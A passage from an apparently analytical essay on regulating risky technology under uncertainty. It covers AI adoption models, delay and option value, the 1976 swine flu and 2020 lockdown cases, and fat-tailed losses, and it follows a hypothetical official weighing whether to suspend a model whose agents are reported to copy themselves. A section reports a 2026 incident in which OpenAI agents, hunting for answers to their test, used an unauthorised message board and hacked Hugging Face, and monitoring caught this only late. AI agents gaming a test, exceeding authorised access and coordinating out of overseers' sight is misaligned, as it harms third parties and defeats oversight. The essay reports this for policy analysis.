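*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the argument from a single decision to the spread of AI through a whole economy. In the model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster will eventually happen, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The harms considered include disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks, and the model assumes that the damage is proportional to the new technology's productivity.

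A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × K

where μ is the probability that the flaw exists, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it does, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and K is what being trapped would cost. In their example μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. Each sector that switches at the start would therefore run a 0.5% risk per year of being trapped in a disaster. Every year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely. After 40 quiet years μ has fallen to about 3%, and the yearly risk to less than 0.1%.

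The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and to speed up adoption as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the possible damage also grows faster, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits keep growing for centuries.

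That result depends heavily on the set-up. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices no output at first. In the faster case, it is almost three times as productive by the time the last sector adopts it. The planner is willing to wait that long partly because it discounts future output at 4% a year while the technology improves at 3.8%, which leaves an effective discount rate of only 0.2%. The model also leaves out patients who die waiting for a cure, the loss at the centre of Bostrom's model. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that the true values are hugely uncertain.

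Their more modest conclusions are easier to accept. Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it may do. One remedy is to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record, while letting other sectors decide whether to use it. They show that some version of this policy does better than letting every sector decide.

### When people can learn only by using the technology

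In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the new technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher's argument for wild land likewise assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not any took place. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use the technology. He thinks lab learning is often the wrong assumption for AI.

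His model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability μ, damage d that is greater than b. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the damage before the second. If they can abandon AI after discovering it, then full use at the start is worthwhile when

μ ≤ (1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b)

where δ is the weight on the second period. (In the January 2024 manuscript the last plus sign appears as a minus, which conflicts with the derivation.)

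Suppose b is 1, d is 5 and both periods count equally. Without learning, AI would be worth using only if the chance of damage were below 20%. With learning by doing, the limit rises to 33%. At a 25% chance of damage, the first period loses 0.25 on average, but there is a 75% chance of discovering that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second period, so the expected total is 0.5. A regulator who waited for proof of safety before allowing any use would never get it, because the evidence comes from use.

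The advice changes if adoption can't be reversed. With the same numbers, full use at the start is best only when the chance of damage is below about 11%. At 20%, the best plan is to adopt at half scale and expand if no harm appears, and above about 23%, the best plan is not to start. Gans's general results compare the best level of first-period adoption with the level that would be best if nobody could learn anything. A planner is "optimistic" if AI seems worth using given the initial probabilities.

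| How people learn | Adoption reversible | Adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower if optimistic, sometimes faster if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans is right that laboratory tests can't answer some questions about AI. A developer can test whether a model writes working code, but may be unable to predict how a million students will use it or how teachers will respond. Gans thinks laboratory tests are most reliable when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as they often do for drugs and building materials. The safety of agents raises a similar problem, since developers may only be able to learn how often agents would try to copy themselves unprompted by observing them in ordinary work.

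Gans's model is much less convincing for a catastrophe. He assumes that damage grows in proportion to use, so a small trial can do only a little harm. But an agent that copies itself from one server could do as much harm as one released everywhere. He also assumes that people can discover the damage and then stop, whereas with a contagious pathogen the first clear sign might be an outbreak. Gans is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and weaknesses in computer security, and says that recent worries about AI largely involve harms of this familiar kind. Learning by doing is a reasonable approach to those harms.

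Some learning can also happen between laboratory testing and wide release. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development, so that people can find harms while there is still time to limit them. Bostrom's late pause would let researchers study a finished system before the public could use it. Gans also suggests funding alternative AI designs even when one design dominates the market. People could then switch if the dominant design turned out to be harmful, which would make adoption easier to reverse.

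### Delays that buy nothing

A delay has no option value if nobody plans to learn anything during it. If the official imposed the three-day hold without arranging a test, the hold would cost $1.07 billion, and on the fourth day the official would face the same choice between an option that costs a further $5 billion and one that costs a further $7.5 billion on average. Much of the long absence from Fukushima's contaminated towns also had no option value, because officials had most of the radiation data they needed long before most people could go home.

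A test is also useless if the official would do the same thing whatever the result. Epstein proved in his farmland model that better information changes the first decision only if it separates messages that would lead to different second decisions. In version B, the result would give the official no reason to suspend if the suspension could prevent only 0.05% of the loss, since suspending would then only break even on a confirmed report. The official could still use the test to direct some other response, but it would not justify holding the model offline in preparation for a suspension.

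The best-known proposal for an AI pause is weak by this standard. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. According to the passage Gans quotes, the laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Good protocols might have been worth six months, but their value would have come from making later systems safer rather than from providing information. The letter named no experiment that could have shown whether the pause should end or continue.

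Opponents of precaution can also ask for a delay that yields no useful information. A company that wants "more research" before anyone restricts its model is proposing to keep the model running in the meantime. The delay has option value only if some result would persuade the company to accept the restriction, and if the restriction would still work by then. Anyone on either side who asks for more time should be able to name the test, the date of the result and what they would do if it went against them.

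## Allowing for hazards that spread faster than evidence

The three-day hold in version B was worthwhile partly because a suspension could still prevent half the loss when the engineers reported. If the agents keep copying themselves in the meantime, a suspension will prevent less of the loss, and proof may come too late to be much use. Whether the official can safely wait depends on how fast the hazard grows compared with how fast people can find out about it.

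### What a delay costs

Someone who leaves a contaminated town a month late receives roughly one extra month's dose. If the contamination is decaying, that month's dose may be higher than later ones, but the total is still limited. Better measurements may also show that there is no need to move. Murakami's team estimated that residents of the nursing homes near Fukushima would have lost only 27 person-days of life to three more months of radiation, so it was worth waiting for almost any useful information.

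A hazard that multiplies is different because each copy or infection causes more. The harm during a delay may be tiny, but all later growth starts from a larger number, so a delay of one doubling time roughly doubles the harm that follows.

Suppose that in version B, as long as the model stays online, the share of the loss that a suspension can prevent halves every day. It falls from 50% to 6.25% after three days. Suspending still costs $5 billion, so the threshold probability rises from 0.1% to

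5 / (0.0625 × 10,000) = 0.8%

In general, if the preventable share starts at e and halves every T days, the threshold after a delay of t days is

2^(t/T) × C / (e × L)

An official who gives the report a 0.5% chance of being true should therefore suspend on Monday, when a suspension would save $25 billion on average. By Thursday it would save only about $3 billion, less than it costs, even though the report is still just as likely to be true. To keep the case for suspending as strong as it was on Monday, the investigation would have to find enough evidence to double the probability every day.

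Waiting saves the official $5 billion if the report is false. Suppose the engineers can find out for certain whether the report is true, at no cost and with the model still online. The official then suspends the model only if they confirm the report.

| Days until proof arrives | Share a suspension can still prevent | Threshold for suspending on that day without proof | Suspending at once beats waiting for proof if the probability is above |
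|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.2% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 6.25% | 0.8% | 0.11% |

If the preventable share stayed at 50%, free and certain proof would always be worth waiting for, however likely the hazard. But if that share halves every day, an official who thinks the report has even a 1% chance of being true should not wait three days for proof while the model runs.

The hold avoids most of this problem because agents that depend on the developer's servers can't spread while the model is offline. At a 1% probability, testing with the model online would cost about $94 billion on average, compared with about $51 billion for the hold.

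All of this depends on an invented growth rate. If the preventable share halved every ten days instead of every day, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 0.12% in three days, and waiting would do little damage. So anyone who says there is no time to investigate should give a doubling time and explain where it came from. The 30 to 60 minutes per copy in the tests by Air's team give only a rough upper limit on speed, because the target machines had no defences. Growth also slows as agents run out of vulnerable servers or a virus runs out of people to infect.

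### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In early 1976, soldiers caught flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Harvey Fineberg, a public health specialist, told WNYC Studios that one of them left his sick bed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The Centers for Disease Control found that he had a swine flu virus of the same type as the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic. Nobody had seen swine flu in humans since the 1920s, according to Government Executive's *Flu’s Fine Line* (2009), so younger people were unlikely to have any immunity.

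In March, President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American against swine flu. Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The government stopped the programme in December after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes death. Health authorities counted 532 people who developed the syndrome that winter after vaccination, though some of them would have fallen ill anyway. Later estimates put the added risk at around one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 cases in all.

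Joseph Califano, the incoming health secretary, asked Fineberg and Richard Neustadt, another Harvard professor, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticised officials for deciding more in March than they had to. The government had to decide quickly whether to make a vaccine, because manufacturers needed months to produce it. Officials could have decided later whether to give it to people, but they treated the two as one decision.

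At least one member of the committee that advised the government on vaccines, the public health professor Russell Alexander, thought it might be better to make the vaccine and store it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He put this so mildly that some colleagues barely remembered it. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that he was generally conservative about putting foreign material into people's bodies.

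Waiting to make the vaccine could have been disastrous, since the epidemic might have peaked before the first doses were ready. Once they had doses, officials could hold off on injecting people with little risk as long as nobody was catching the disease. By October, they had watched for seven months without finding sustained spread outside Fort Dix. The southern hemisphere's winter had also passed without an epidemic, which was stronger evidence than the quiet northern summer because flu spreads poorly in summer.

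The programme's supporters reasonably replied that a stockpile might fail against a fast epidemic. Flu can cross a country in weeks, while a stored vaccine must first be distributed and injected, and immunity then takes about two weeks to develop.

Counting only lives, the vaccinations may even have been defensible in advance. If about one in twenty of the extra Guillain-Barré cases was fatal, the vaccine killed roughly 20 people. The flu pandemic of 1957 killed at least 70,000 Americans. If the vaccinations would have prevented only 10,000 deaths in a similar pandemic, a 0.2% chance of one (20 / 10,000) was enough for the expected lives saved to equal the lives lost. But this calculation leaves out the people the vaccine paralysed, the money spent and the damage to public trust in health authorities. Nobody could have done it in March, when the side effect was unknown.

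The worse mistake was having no plan to reconsider. In *Reflections*, a later chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg take up a recommendation from Congress's auditors that officials set dates for formally reviewing any programme they start on very limited data. At a review in September, officials could have asked whether seven months without an epidemic had changed the odds enough to justify keeping the vaccine in storage.

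### The lockdown of March 2020

In 2020 the UK government made the opposite mistake and acted too late. England recorded its first death from Covid-19 on 5 March. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from others and told households where anyone had symptoms to stay at home. It ordered a full lockdown a week later.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. According to the modelling the inquiry used, this would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July. She also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the governments had introduced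 the preceding advisory restrictions sooner.

The death estimate comes from a model of the epidemic by researchers at Imperial College London. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibody surveys, then reran it with different lockdown dates.

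| Change to England's first lockdown | Estimated effect on deaths |
|---|---|
| Begins one week earlier | 23,000 fewer by 1 July |
| Begins one week later | 84,200 more by 1 July |
| Ends two weeks earlier | 9,400 more by 2 December |
| Ends two weeks later | 8,300 fewer by 2 December |

If these estimates are roughly right, one week of lockdown at the start prevented nearly three times as many deaths as two weeks at the end. Infections were multiplying when the lockdown began and falling when it ended, so each day of lockdown prevented far more deaths early on. Starting a week later would have multiplied deaths by about 2.7, which corresponds to a doubling time of roughly five days.

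The estimates are much less certain than the inquiry's summary implied. The 95% range for deaths with an earlier lockdown runs from 15,900 to 38,400, compared with 48,600 in the model's version of what happened. Knock and colleagues also warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward. The inquiry's figure only covers deaths up to 1 July, not the whole pandemic.

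In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, complained to the inquiry in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He objected to the executive summary's statement that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. He had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 fewer deaths in the simulation therefore resulted from starting the whole response earlier, but the summary attributes them to an earlier lockdown alone.

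In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definite. He replied that Hallett had based her conclusion about timing on all the evidence and had used the model as an illustration. That is a fair defence of the conclusion, but the number still has little support beyond the model.

Other researchers reject the model's estimates. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model and found that its results depended on strong assumptions. Knock's team had allowed the trend in transmission to change only at 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements or measures. Wood and Wit let the data determine the timing and corrected two assumptions about how quickly people fell ill and went to hospital. They then found that infections were probably in substantial decline some days before the lockdown.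 Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, had reached a similar result by working backwards from deaths.

This is good reason to doubt that the compulsory lockdown reversed the epidemic's growth, but it is weaker evidence against acting earlier. If the advice of 16 March was the main cause of the reversal, giving it a week sooner would probably also have saved many lives, which fits Hallett's view that earlier restrictions might have made a lockdown unnecessary. But alarming news from Italy may have led some people to stay at home whatever the government advised, and earlier advice might have persuaded fewer people.

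A second model has a similar result on timing, and some of the same difficulties. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* suggests that introducing all the measures a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths in England by 1 June and cut the lockdown from 69 days to 35. These numbers are rough because the model relies on confirmed cases at a time when few people could get a test. But if only their direction is right, acting earlier would still have reduced the harm from both the virus and the response. At Fukushima, by contrast, acting sooner meant moving frail people before anyone was ready to look after them.

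Lockdown's critics can object that the inquiry gave too little weight to the harm lockdowns caused. Hallett found that ministers had not properly examined the likely effects on schoolchildren, vulnerable people and the economy. Wood and Wit cite an estimate that the economic shock of 2008 led to the loss of at least 9 million years of life in the UK, compared with about 3 million for a Covid-19 epidemic with minimal controls. The comparison is loose, because many things affect the life expectancy of poorer people, and an epidemic with minimal controls would also have damaged the economy. But it shows why decision-makers should ask whether a milder, earlier measure would be enough. An inquiry witness makes the same argument in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, and says he heard surprisingly little about it at the hearings.

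### Could one rule have got both right?

Officials in 1976 had frightening evidence about the virus's severity, but no sign that it was spreading beyond one army base. In early March 2020, nobody was sure how deadly Covid-19 was, but it was plainly spreading in several countries.

A rule that separates preparing measures from imposing them might have worked in both cases. When a hazard looks severe, officials should immediately start any preparation that takes a long time and harms few people. They should impose measures on the public once there is good evidence of sustained spread. In 1976 this would have meant making the vaccine and storing it. In 2020 it would have meant planning restrictions in January or February and introducing them before 16 March.

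The evidence of spread would have had to include data from other countries, because a government that waited for reliable counts at home would have been late even if it had followed the rule exactly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* explains that officials did not appreciate how far the virus had spread undetected in the UK, because testing capacity was limited and surveillance inadequate. By 13 March they knew that there were several times as many cases as they had estimated.

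It is easy to design a rule that fits two cases whose outcomes are known. The 2009 swine flu pandemic is a harder test. That virus spread around the world within months but killed far fewer people than many had feared. A government that imposed lockdowns as soon as it saw sustained spread would have overreacted. The rule therefore also needs an estimate of severity, and such estimates are often poor in the first weeks.

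The official with the report of self-copying agents can easily follow the first half of the rule. The developer can prepare to switch the model off and find out which customers need a fallback, with little effort or expense. The second half is more dangerous than it was for flu or Covid-19. If the agents double every day, waiting for two daily counts to confirm that they are spreading would reduce the preventable share from 50% to 12.5%. Counts can also rise because investigators look harder, as Covid-19 case counts did when laboratories ran more tests.

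### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives some idea of how long detection can take. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour behind the attack emerges among agents at OpenAI |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
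| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its first public statement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to realise that its own agents were behind it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on the company's talk at a security conference, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then the attack had been over for a week, so OpenAI's later pauses in training could only protect against another attack.

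In the invented example, if the preventable share halved every day, a nine-day delay would cut it from 50% to about 0.1% and raise the threshold in version B to about 51%. The official would then need to think the report more likely true than false for a suspension to be worth its $5 billion cost, even with $10 trillion at stake.

OpenAI says the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring would therefore have solved only part of the problem, because someone must also recognise a warning and have the authority to act on it.

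Most of the evidence about those earlier weeks comes from OpenAI. The company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board that week, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

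Those numbers are large, but they count the agents that joined an attack and don't measure how quickly an agent can copy itself. The agents ran in OpenAI's own test, so the company could in principle have stopped them all once it knew what they were doing. A suspension would then have prevented most of any further harm, unlike in version B, where some agents have escaped the developer's control.

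The agents' goal seems to have limited the damage too. They were looking for answers to their test, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face also helped by cutting off the credentials before OpenAI got in touch. An agent that was trying to destroy data, or that kept running after its developer tried to stop it, might have done far more harm with similar access.

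People who fear an AI catastrophe can reasonably take the attack as evidence that agents will break into other companies' systems without being told to, at least in a hacking test with reduced safeguards. The attack makes parts of the official's report more believable. But it gives no estimate of how likely agents are to copy themselves beyond recovery, and no evidence that the damage could reach $10 trillion.

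## Deciding when the probability cannot be trusted

The official's calculations so far have all required a probability that the report is true and a figure for the loss, and the attack on Hugging Face provided neither. Suppose one adviser puts the probability at 0.01%, another at 1% and another at 20%, and none can show that the others are wrong. This is deep uncertainty, in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. An ex ante cost-benefit test compares the cost of a measure with the harm people expect it to prevent, before anyone knows the outcome. In version B, an official who ran this test would leave the model online using the 0.01% estimate, but suspend it using the 1% or 20% estimate.

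The size of the loss can be even harder to estimate. For some hazards, the average loss depends almost entirely on how extreme a disaster the analyst is willing to consider.

### An average that depends on its ceiling

Adult height has a thin tail. The tallest man on record was 8 feet 11 inches, and nobody expects to find one who is 12 feet tall. When a distribution has a fat tail, extremes are common enough to dominate the average. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) uses share prices as an example. The largest monthly rise in the main US share index between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been about 16%. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes also have fat tails.

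Suppose the loss from a true report, in billions of dollars, exceeds x with probability 1/√x, for any x of 1 or more. Half of all such losses would be below $4 billion. But one in a hundred would exceed $10 trillion, and one in a thousand would exceed $1,000 trillion, which is more than eight years of world output. Without a ceiling, the average is infinite. To get a usable number, the analyst picks a ceiling M and counts every larger loss as M. The average is then

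1 + ∫₁ᴹ (1/√x) dx = 2√M − 1

The last column below applies the threshold formula to the 14-day suspension, which costs $5 billion and prevents half the loss.

| Ceiling | Chance that the loss exceeds it | Average loss | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | $19 billion | 53% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | $199 billion | 5% |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.1% | $1,999 billion | 0.5% |

The hazard is the same in every row, so an analyst who raises the ceiling from the lowest figure to the highest cuts the threshold by a factor of about 100 without learning anything new about the agents.

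Experience is little help in choosing the ceiling. There is a 37% chance that 100 losses from this distribution would include none above $10 trillion. Yet with the ceiling at $10 trillion, losses of that size or more account for half of the $199 billion average.

In practice, losses must have some ceiling, since people can't lose more than everything they have. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner, who put the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. With that as the ceiling, the threshold would be about 0.65%. But other estimates are far higher, so setting a ceiling still requires agreement on the cost of extinction.

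### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The example above assumed a fat tail. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a fat tail appears whenever people have to judge the scale of a possible catastrophe from limited experience. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he derived a result now known as the dismal theorem.

Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, after subtracting any damage. Weitzman assumes constant relative risk aversion, η, so an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) times what it is worth today. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level.

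Let Y be the natural logarithm of C. Nobody knows how widely Y can vary. People estimate its spread from n past observations, combined with a prior belief that favours no particular scale. If they knew the spread and Y followed a bell curve, the averages would all be finite. Because they don't know it, they have to average over every value it might have, and the result is a distribution with a fatter tail. Far from the centre, its density shrinks only in proportion to

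|Y|^−(n + k)

where k measures the strength of the prior belief. The value of an extra unit, e^(−ηY), grows exponentially as Y falls. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so

E[C^(−η)] = ∞

Weitzman uses this average to measure how much consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future. If the average is infinite, they would give up almost anything for that unit.

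If η = 2, for example, each further tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much. If n + k = 20, the density drops steeply at first, but from the tenth tenfold fall to the eleventh it drops only to about 15% of its previous value, since (10/11)^20 is about 0.15. The contribution to the average therefore rises about fifteenfold at that step, and by more at each later one. With more observations, this effect begins at larger falls in consumption, but no finite number of observations removes it.

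Weitzman made the average finite by putting a very large price on the survival of civilisation, much as regulators put a price on a statistical life. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. His results then depended mainly on that price and on the bad tail, which could matter more than the discount rate that economists had argued about for years. He thought analysts who leave out the tail have to explain why it doesn't matter.

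Weitzman also argued that a vaguer estimate of an extreme loss deserves more weight, other things being equal, because the vagueness itself fattens the tail of the probability distribution. This reverses the common objection that tiny, speculative probabilities are unscientific and should be dismissed. His own climate figures included a 1% chance of 20°C of warming in about two centuries. He called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and said his argument did not depend on them.

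### Nordhaus's reply

The Yale economist William Nordhaus agreed that extreme events sometimes matter a great deal, but he thought the theorem rested on very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) identifies two conditions the theorem needs. Utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be fat enough for the rising value of consumption to outweigh the falling probability.

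Nordhaus illustrates the problem with unlimited utility by supposing that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, the world should pay however unlikely the impact is, even at a probability of 10^−20 or 10^−1,000,000. Nobody behaves like this, and humanity spends perhaps $4 million a year on finding and tracking dangerous asteroids, according to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

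This objection seems right. In the numerical example, after ten tenfold falls people consume a ten-billionth of what they do today, and they would have starved long before that. The infinity comes from situations in which nobody is alive to value anything. But even if we accept that there is a finite limit, we still don't know what it should be, and the answer can depend heavily on it.

Nordhaus tested whether real tails are fat enough by looking at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per head fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. In his simplified model, where the tail of these falls follows a power law with exponent k, the average value of an extra unit is infinite only if relative risk aversion is at least k + 1. His estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. If k is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least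 4, which he considers higher than economists normally observe.

This evidence is weak for a global catastrophe. Each of those countries collapsed while most of the world could still trade with it and send aid, so the sample includes only bounded hazards. It also can't include an extinction.

Nordhaus also used ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply, writing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage that much warming would do, so the loss is still practically unbounded.

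Nordhaus also notes that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policy, and this point is more useful to someone choosing a measure. If the worst asteroids would destroy the Earth whatever anyone did, they could dominate the average loss and still have no bearing on which policy to choose. Likewise, damage from agents that already run on their own weights has no bearing on whether to order a suspension, because a suspension can't stop it.

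Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed less than the word "infinite" suggests. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the "simple basic ideas" behind his approach than to the technicalities. Nordhaus wanted analysts to watch for catastrophes the theorem might apply to, and his examples included "robotic enslavement".

### Several catastrophes at once

As Reason reports, Nordhaus also pointed out that climate change is one of many potential catastrophes, along with engineered organisms, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. If each justified almost unlimited spending, society could not pay to address them all. Ian Martin of the London School of Economics and Robert Pindyck of MIT showed that a similar problem arises even when every loss is finite and every probability is known.

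*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example in which two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Welfare in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a total closer to zero is better.

| What society averts | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
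|---|---|---|---|
| Neither catastrophe | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe on its own. Averting each one costs 35%, so each project passes the cost-benefit test. But averting both is worse than averting only one, because once one catastrophe has been averted, people would give up at most 33% of their remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than it costs.

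Society also cannot simply deal with the most pressing catastrophe and then consider the next. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. If society could avert only one, it should choose the one whose prevention has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, but the best overall plan is to avert the other two and not that one.

Other dangers can also make a measure more valuable. In the example, people would pay 33% to avert one catastrophe if it were the only one. They would pay 40% if the other were also coming, because they would expect to be poorer and to have greater need of whatever they could save.

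None of this matters much for a single $5 billion suspension, because the ordinary test works well for measures that are small compared with the economy. But Martin and Pindyck note that many small projects together can have the same effect as a large one. An official with a standing rule to suspend a model after every report like this one would have to consider the total cost of the suspensions.

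The result matters more for estimates of what AI safety as a whole is worth. If society gave up the 87.5% of consumption that Growiec and Prettner calculated, it would have an eighth left for pandemics, nuclear war and everything people need to live. Martin and Pindyck's 2014 working paper describes the extreme case of a large number of identical catastrophes, each worth averting on its own. Averting all of them would reduce consumption almost to zero.

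### How far apart the AI estimates are

Martin and Pindyck's method requires a probability for each catastrophe, but published probabilities for AI catastrophe vary enormously, as Growiec and Prettner's list of individual estimates shows.

Some of this spread could arise because people answered different questions or hadn't thought about them for long. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tried to remove those causes by having 22 forecasters and experts debate over several weeks. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% limit lies between the two, so their planner would accept a growth-boosting AI on the sceptics' figure and refuse it on the worried group's.

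Physicists have had similar trouble with much better evidence. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) describes the safety reviews for a US particle collider that opened at Brookhaven in 2000. Some people feared that the collider might create a particle that would turn the Earth into a ball of ultra-dense matter about 100 metres across. The Brookhaven team's upper bounds on the yearly chance of this ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on its assumptions. At Posner's minimum price for extinction, the expected loss is $12 billion a year with the highest bound and $1,200 a year with the lowest. The team could reason from physical theory and from the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays, but AI forecasters have no comparable theory or evidence.

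The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too weak to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they explain that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to cope with harm from any source, through measures such as better defences against cyberattacks. They also think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

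In a 2022 book chapter, the legal scholar John McGinnis found "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He reasoned that the benefits of AI are certain, while experts disagree about whether the danger exists, and that regulators should wait until they know more. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes him alongside Castro and McLaughlin, who warn that rules based on exaggerated fears would slow economic growth and social progress.

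Druzin and colleagues argue the opposite, that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction, and that waiting for proof may mean acting too late. They start from the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, which applied the principle to the environment, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues say that the principle now extends to dangerous technologies and that the right to life, which many treaties protect, supports the same duty.

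The legal claim is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues cite a World Trade Organization panel that found no authoritative ruling recognising precaution as a general principle of international law, and a scholar who thinks it covers only the environment. They also concede that requiring developers to prove their products safe does not yet have enough international support. Even if the duty exists, it only requires states to do something cost-effective, which doesn't settle whether an official should suspend a model.

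Both sides infer too much from the lack of a reliable probability. Druzin and colleagues rely on general agreement that the risk is above zero, but the risk from Nordhaus's asteroid is also above zero. McGinnis treats a lack of consensus almost as if it were evidence of safety. His advice to wait makes sense only if we will learn what we need to know in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are poorly supported. But an official who refuses to use any probability must still decide what to do about the model. Someone who leaves the model running in version B is acting as if the report had less than a 0.1% chance of being true. Phillips-Robins makes this objection to deep uncertainty in general, which he calls "an incoherent concept" in practical policymaking. That goes too far if the term means only that informed people disagree, as they plainly do. His argument shows that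 a decision implies some probability, but not that the number can be trusted.

### Break-even analysis

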